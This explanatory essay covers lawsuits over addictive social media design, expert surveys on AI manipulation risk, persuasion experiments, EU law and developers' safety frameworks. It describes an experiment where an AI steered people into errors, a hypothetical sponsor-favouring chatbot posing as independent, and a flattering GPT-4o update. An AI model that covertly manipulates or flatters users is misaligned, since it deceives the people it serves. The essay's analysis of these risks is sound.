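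Dozens of American states have sued Meta over features they say kept children hooked, and thousands of families and school districts have brought similar cases against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached a verdict in the first of the personal injury cases to go to trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps' design made her use them compulsively and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

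The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

An American civil jury has to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. This jury considered one person, and her family, school and earlier difficulties could also have contributed to her problems. It found that these products substantially harmed her, which doesn't show how many other users they harm. The verdict also doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of notifications or endless scrolling.

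A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. That case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and what Meta had told the public, so it provides less evidence about whether feeds change what people want or make it harder to stop using them.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke European law. The Commission named endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how much time children spent on it at night. It also said that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took too much effort to set up.

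TikTok called the Commission's description false. The finding is preliminary, made before TikTok had fully answered the case, so it doesn't establish that the company broke the law. Like other usage data, the signs of compulsive use also don't by themselves show that the app caused the behavior, because a teenager may be awake at midnight watching videos for reasons that have little to do with the app.

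The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. If TikTok made these changes only in Europe, researchers would have a natural experiment that covered whole groups of friends rather than one person's feed.

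## How surveys, laws and developers classify the risk

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two products had harmed one young woman, while legislators and AI developers face the broader question of whether influence on people's minds needs a separate risk category with its own rules and tests. Many experts think it does, but they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

### What AI researchers worry about

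In the 2023 edition of the longest-running large survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 79 per cent thought the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Only the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, scored higher, at 86 per cent.

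The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers took the survey in December 2024, and the project published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new figures as 77 per cent for manipulation and 83 per cent for false information. The two-point fall for manipulation is small enough to be chance. By comparison, 46 per cent were as worried about a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

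These figures measure concern rather than harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that a scenario might worry people because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Someone who expects a lot of mild manipulation could give the same answer as someone who fears a small chance that democracy will be ruined. The manipulation scenario also covers both a government that uses AI to write propaganda and a feed that changes opinions while being optimized for clicks, but it excludes influence on what people buy.

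How the question is asked also matters. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence as their main one. People may call a risk serious when they see it on a list but not think of it first. The latest AI Impacts survey received responses to about 10 per cent of its 19,874 invitations, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Respondents also answered it more than a year before ChatGPT carried advertisements.

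*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller study that asked experts about probability and severity separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected false information to be among the five most severe over the next five years, along with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

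In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 22.1 per cent of the experts put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns, compared with 26.8 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that people would adopt cost-effective precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but disinformation wasn't one of them. They therefore seem to regard it as severe but more manageable than risks such as weapons. These are forecasts, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Damage to democracy is much harder to recognise than the other two.

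The public is also worried. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which most Americans, across the political spectrum, were highly concerned about fake information on election candidates. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27 per cent said that advertisements would make them less willing to use personalisation. People might therefore protect themselves by revealing less, although stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour.

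### How strong the evidence is

In the 2026 edition of the same safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. They put dependence on AI and weakened critical thinking in a separate chapter on human autonomy, among the risks that come from widespread use. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards sponsors fits neither category well, because its owner may be an ordinary business and the damage to each customer may be small. The report discusses sponsored content in chatbots as one of many examples of influence.

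They consider the laboratory evidence fairly strong. In the experiments they review, AI was often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. Some of the effects went beyond political opinions:

| What the AI did | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against conspiracy theories over three exchanges | 2,190 | Belief fell by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later |
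| Suggested wording as people wrote about social media | 1,506 | Beliefs moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the bias |
| Tried to make people commit errors in realistic tasks lasting half an hour | 108 | The error rate rose by 40 points |

The writing experiment is the most relevant to hidden influence because the participants thought they were getting help with their own text. The category is awkward because it also includes cases like the conspiracy experiment, where the model changed deeply held beliefs but did so with evidence, and most people would approve of the result.

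Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than manipulation by people. When AI companies investigated propaganda campaigns that used their models, they found few signs that people had shared the material widely. About 1 per cent of the content that social media users or companies flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated, but this figure excludes content that nobody flags, or that nobody recognises as AI-generated.

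Effects found in experiments might be smaller in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues found that reaching an audience is expensive, and people outside an experiment also hear competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds.

The 2025 edition addresses more directly whether the risk is distinctive. It reports some evidence that AI can use tactics to which people are especially vulnerable because they learned to defend themselves against other people, not machines. In the later experiments, the best candidate for such a tactic is the speed at which models produce factual claims, which gave them their lead over champion debaters. No person can produce claims that fast, so few people will have learned to be wary of it.

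### Rules for damage and rules for influence

Regulators and courts can assess physical harm without asking whether the victim's wishes were really their own. To reduce sulphur in the air, a government can measure the gas leaving a power station's chimney, estimate the damage from each tonne and charge the station that amount. A car safety standard can rely on a crash test, and if a toaster burns down a kitchen, a court can make the manufacturer pay for the repairs. It is still hard to price a life or prove that one chimney caused one child's asthma.

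Rules on influence must either answer that question or avoid it. If a shopper buys a $60 kettle after talking to a chatbot and is pleased with it, an inspector can't tell from the kettle whether anything went wrong. Courts dealt with similar cases long before computers. In fraud cases they look for a false statement. They can also cancel a gift, such as a house that an elderly man signed over to a carer he depended on. In both cases the court relies partly on something visible, such as a lie or a relationship, and doesn't have to read the person's mind.

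### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act addresses the question more directly by banning certain manipulative AI systems (Article 5(1)(a)) and certain systems that exploit vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

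Suppose a shop's chatbot claims to give independent advice, but the shop has told it to favour a sponsor. The chatbot persuades a customer to buy a kettle for $60 when an equally good one costs $40. The table shows how each element of Article 5(1)(a) applies to this case.

| Element | The kettle chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
| It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably, because the shop told it to pose as independent |
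| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because the customer lacks an important fact but can still compare prices |
| People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | True of some customers, hard to prove for any one of them |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not, because the customer loses $20 |

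An experiment could help with the fourth element. If a company's customers responded to concealed persuasion as people in the bookshop study did, a regulator could conclude that the chatbot had changed about 18 of every 100 choices, but could not identify which ones. The company would usually hold the records needed for such a comparison.

The fifth element is the main obstacle. The Act's introductory notes mention health and financial interests and allow for harm that accumulates over time, and Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to a group. A regulator could therefore argue that a million customers who each lost $20 had together suffered significant harm. It is unclear whether a court would accept adding up small losses in this way. Significant harm would be much easier to prove if the chatbot had sold a ruinous loan instead of a kettle.

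Article 5(1)(b) applies, with or without deception, when a system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that identified people in severe debt and pressed payday loans on them could be covered even if it openly named the lender. The kettle chatbot wouldn't be, unless it singled out such a group and did serious harm. Someone who shops badly when tired, or who has just lost a parent, may be easy to exploit without belonging to any of the listed groups.

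The wording has other weaknesses. "Subliminal" usually describes images or sounds too brief or faint to perceive consciously, and feeds and chatbots mostly don't rely on these. "Purposefully" fits poorly with software that learns to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The ban does cover systems that have a distorting effect without aiming for one, but a regulator must still show that the technique itself was of a banned kind.

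The Act's harm requirement also separates it from Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them better off. Under the Act, taking away someone's control over a decision isn't enough unless it causes further harm or is likely to. Legislators have a practical reason for this limit, because without it a regulator might have to investigate shop assistants who flatter customers and cafeterias that put fruit at eye level.

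Older consumer law probably fits the kettle case better. Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by failing to make clear that a message is commercial, if this isn't obvious and the omission is likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they wouldn't otherwise have bought. The directive doesn't require significant harm. Hidden sponsorship was an unfair practice long before chatbots, which suggests that this part of the risk needs better enforcement more than a new category. The law is less clear about a chatbot that discloses its sponsor and then makes every rival product sound dull.

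### Rules on design, labels and age

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how online platforms work, so an inspector can often check compliance without judging any user's decision:

- Platforms may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, or to impair their ability to make free and informed decisions in other ways.
- They must label each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. They may not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation, or show minors advertisements based on profiling.
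- They must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and assess and reduce risks such as harm to users' mental health.

The first rule comes closest to banning manipulation in general, and it doesn't require significant harm. But it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, including many of the tricks a seller might play on a customer. The duty to reduce risks may matter more, and it is part of the European Commission's case against TikTok.

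Experiments give mixed support to the other rules. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot kept much of its influence despite labels and a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that telling people that AI wrote something hasn't proved effective against manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are deceived just as often. A chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook but didn't detectably change their politics. An optional feed may also help few people if most never choose it.

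The Act's rules for platforms also fit some chatbots badly. They apply to services that store information from users and distribute it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A shop that sells its own goods through its own chatbot generally isn't a platform in this sense, and has to follow consumer law instead.

The Commission has been preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to approve a proposal, so new duties are unlikely to take effect soon.

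Ji and colleagues report that US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ban would not protect adults. For minors, it avoids the hardest question, because a court would have to establish only that the user was a child and that the chatbot showed an advertisement. The company would still have to find out which users are children. OpenAI already says it shows no advertisements to people it identifies as under 18, so for ChatGPT the ban would mainly make that promise a legal duty.

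### Why two developers chose differently

The largest AI developers publish documents that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion as well as cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. The company later rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk, the second of four levels, because of its persuasive writing.

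OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of propaganda operations. The revised framework focuses on harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects are usually gradual and people can return to their earlier opinions.

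That is a reasonable way to choose emergencies, but it excludes slow harm almost by definition. If a chatbot made people slightly worse judges of their own interests each year, no single moment would count as an emergency. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after it published the new framework. The old category might not have prevented that release, because it covered changing people's beliefs, and the updated model mostly praised beliefs they already had.

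Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, which includes the work by El-Sayed and colleagues.

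The companies disagree less than these decisions suggest. Both frameworks concern harm on a very large scale, so neither is meant to cover the kettle chatbot. OpenAI continued to treat political persuasion as a problem, but addressed it through usage rules that it can enforce against individual customers. Such rules work best against manipulation by customers and offer less protection when the developer's own training or business model creates the influence. Google DeepMind's focus on misuse has a similar gap.

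European rules have narrowed the difference further. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that the makers of the most advanced models must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google and OpenAI signed the code. OpenAI therefore agreed to assess manipulation for the European market three months after it removed persuasion from its own list.
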